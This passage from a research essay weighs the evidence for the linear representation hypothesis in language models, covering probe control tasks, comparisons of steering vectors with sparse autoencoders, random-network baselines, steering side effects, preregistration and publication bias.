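The 99% result is weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than it appears. The claim that this model represents disc colour linearly is still false, and researchers saved the hypothesis by replacing the failed feature with a related one. Lee and colleagues point out that such redefinitions help make the weak form hard to refute. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron that stores the square of a distance in order to calculate gravity, which could be called either a non-linear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. The new labels count as a discovery only because they predicted the effects of the edits.

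### 950 concepts and an autoencoder

Testing a long list of concepts helps protect against favourable choices. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla (2026) tested 950 concepts from AxBench and a set of security topics. Shukla reasoned that a concept's steering vector should resemble the sparse-autoencoder feature for the same concept, and checked whether that feature was among the 20 that best matched the vector. The test covered four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT (2024).

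It was there for at most 0.4% of concepts, or about four in 950. After a Bonferroni correction for the 20 combinations of method and layer, none of the rates was significantly above chance. Vectors computed without gradient training matched some features, but mostly ones for formatting and syntax. The gradient-trained vectors changed the model's behaviour most, yet were nearly perpendicular to the features for their concepts.

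Whether this counts against the steering vectors depends on whether the autoencoder is a fair standard. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, give two reasons for doubt. An autoencoder measures each feature in a vector v roughly as

f = max(0, w · v + b)

where w is the feature's reading direction and b is a constant that training has adjusted to ordinary hidden states. A steering vector is a difference between hidden states, so it is much shorter and lacks whatever those states have in common. The constant b then dominates. When Mayne and colleagues analysed a corrigibility vector in a Gemma 2 model, the strongest feature had a value of 95.0. For a vector of zeros, the same feature came out strongest, at 89.1.

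The formula also can't give a negative value. If steering towards honesty works partly by reducing a feature for flattery, the autoencoder gives flattery a value of zero or activates some other feature that points the opposite way. In the corrigibility experiment, about half of the features involved were stronger in the prompts whose states the method subtracts, so the analysis left out much of what the vector does.

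These problems arise when a steering vector is passed through the autoencoder, so they don't explain why the gradient-trained vectors were nearly perpendicular to the features. But the features themselves are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that retraining the same autoencoder from another random start reproduces only about 30% of its features. An autoencoder may also lack a feature for the concept, as *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) points out for honesty.

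For a fairer comparison, Mayne and colleagues suggest analysing the two sets of hidden states separately and then subtracting the results. Looking at how steering changes a model's features can also give a more positive picture. In an example from *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), steering with a vector for "service" raised the share of service-related features from 4.4% to 15.9%, even though the text hardly changed. This is a single example, whereas Shukla tested hundreds of concepts.

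Shukla's result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which each concept has one direction and any good linear method will find it. If that were true, steering vectors and autoencoder features should agree far more often than they do. The result doesn't show that steering vectors fail to represent their concepts.

### Controls for probes

A probe can score well because it has learned the task itself from the identity of each word alone. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a 2018 language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. The probe's selectivity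 is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large network could have reached its score largely by memorising. Even the linear probe learned 71% of the random labels, so high linear accuracy isn't sufficient evidence either. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the design of the control, because a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in the real task, whereas each word has only one label in the control task. The two tasks therefore differ in more than whether the labels are meaningful.

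A control works best when it tests for the specific shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when inserted elsewhere. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, so they detected more than position. Shuffling the pairs in an analogy relation serves the same purpose for word offsets.

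An untrained network is another useful baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from an experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. A standard analysis without a correction for multiple tests found brain activity that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper repeats the mistake with a BERT model with random weights. Several of the model's internal directions correlated with whether film reviews were positive, and a sentiment probe scored above chance.

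A correction for multiple tests removes such weak correlations, but not every false success of this kind. Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn from them that "awful" tends to appear in bad reviews. Probe results should therefore be judged by how much better the probe does on the trained network than on a random one. For Othello-GPT the difference is large, with 99% on the trained network and about 35% on the random one.

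Researchers should also try a non-linear probe, because a linear one can miss information that the model encodes non-linearly. The high accuracy of a non-linear probe was the clue that Othello-GPT tracked the board at all. Lee and colleagues mention a similar case from 2021, in which a non-linear probe recovered sentences' grammatical structure more accurately than linear probes in several languages.

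### Controls for steering

For steering, the simplest safeguard is to choose the settings on one set of questions and report the results on another. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, chose the steering strength this way, although 12–15% of the test questions were also used in the tuning. It also compared each vector with ten random ones and corrected for the number of conditions.

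A steering vector can improve a model's score on the target behaviour without having the intended effect. Suppose a model too often judges valid arguments invalid under one logical rule. A vector that makes it answer "valid" more often, whatever the argument, will raise its score on that rule without improving its reasoning. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proposes testing such vectors on rules the model already handles well, where a general push towards one answer should lower accuracy. In these tests, steering that had seemed to repair the model's reasoning often imposed the same bias on the other rules too.

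Side effects on unrelated abilities are easier to measure. *LocUS* tests how well the steered model predicts Wikipedia text and answers general knowledge questions. But Goyal and Daumé find in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* that few evaluations check whether steering changes only the intended property, and that closely related behaviours get particularly little attention. These behaviours matter most for claims about what a vector represents. If a vector for refusing harmful requests also makes the model refuse harmless ones, it may represent refusal in general rather than harm.

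### Fixing the claim in advance

Lee and colleagues propose a definition that would make each claim about linearity testable. It requires researchers to fix the model M, the location l in the network, the feature f and the distribution of texts D. They also have to choose a measure of error and the largest error ε they will accept. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant b satisfy

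average error of W h(x) + b as a prediction of f(x), over texts x from D ≤ ε

where h(x) is the hidden state at l. Lee and colleagues call this a claim about the formation of a representation. A claim about its use is separate, and requires that a specified change to the hidden state changes the model's output in the way the feature predicts. In Othello-GPT, the probes test formation and the edits test use.

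Applying the definition to Othello-GPT makes the dispute about labels more precise. The best linear probe for a disc's colour has an error of 25%, while the best one for whether the disc belongs to the player about to move or the opponent has an error below 1%. With ε set at 5%, only the claim about ownership is true. If researchers could choose ε after seeing the results, they could set it at 30% and make both claims true.

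The definition alone doesn't prevent selection. A researcher could test 20 combinations of layer and feature, each precisely stated, and publish the one that passed. Preventing this requires a record of what the researcher planned or tried. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before running the study. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) calls for organised collections of experiments on particular claims, and gives the linear representation hypothesis as an example.

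### Has anyone measured publication bias?

Nobody appears to have measured publication bias in research on linear representations, and the closest figures come from other fields. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of ordinary papers reported positive results, compared with 44% of papers that journals had agreed to publish whatever the outcome. It also cites a review of 82 articles on machine learning for equations about fluids, 93% of which claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

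Interpretability may differ, because a striking counterexample, such as weekday circles or onion codes, can attract as much attention as a success. Dull failures, such as a probe that didn't work for one ordinary concept, are the most likely to go unreported.

Suppose, for illustration, that 30 of 100 concepts are linear, and that a test detects 90% of the linear ones and wrongly classifies 5% of the others as linear. It gives about 30 positive results, of which 27 are correct. If researchers publish every positive result but only a fifth of the negative ones, 69% of the published results will be positive, although only 30% of the concepts are linear. Most of the published successes are still real, so this kind of publication bias would barely weaken the evidence for the weak form of the hypothesis. But estimates of the share of linear features based on published results would be far too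 high.

### Results that recur

Selection is a poor explanation for results that keep appearing in new models. Four independent tests, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would all succeed by chance only once in 160,000 attempts. Lee and colleagues list linear results for sentiment in GPT-2, GPT-J, OPT, Pythia and LLaMA-3, and for truthfulness in three sizes of LLaMA-2 and in Qwen 2.5. Relation maps from countries to capitals worked in GPT-J and OLMo-3-7B, which came out four years apart. Regular offsets for word forms appear in word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input table and LLaMA-2's unembedding.

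Some of these results also hold up against shuffled data or across languages. Lee and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which embeddings matched attributes such as gender, age and occupation better than when the researchers shuffled which attributes went with which embeddings. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* found that a model shares autoencoder features for grammatical concepts across very different languages.

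The tests aren't fully independent, because the models learn from overlapping text and researchers reuse the same lists of words and questions. Studies that reuse a flawed dataset would reproduce the flaw along with the result. But shared flaws can't easily explain why methods as different as word offsets and edits of hidden states succeed with the same kinds of concept.

Recurrence is also weak evidence about the concepts that nobody tested. Researchers return to gender, capitals, sentiment and truthfulness partly because these worked before. Longer lists, such as the 47 relations that Hernandez and colleagues tested in GPT-J, give more mixed results, and even that list wasn't a random sample of the relations the model encodes.
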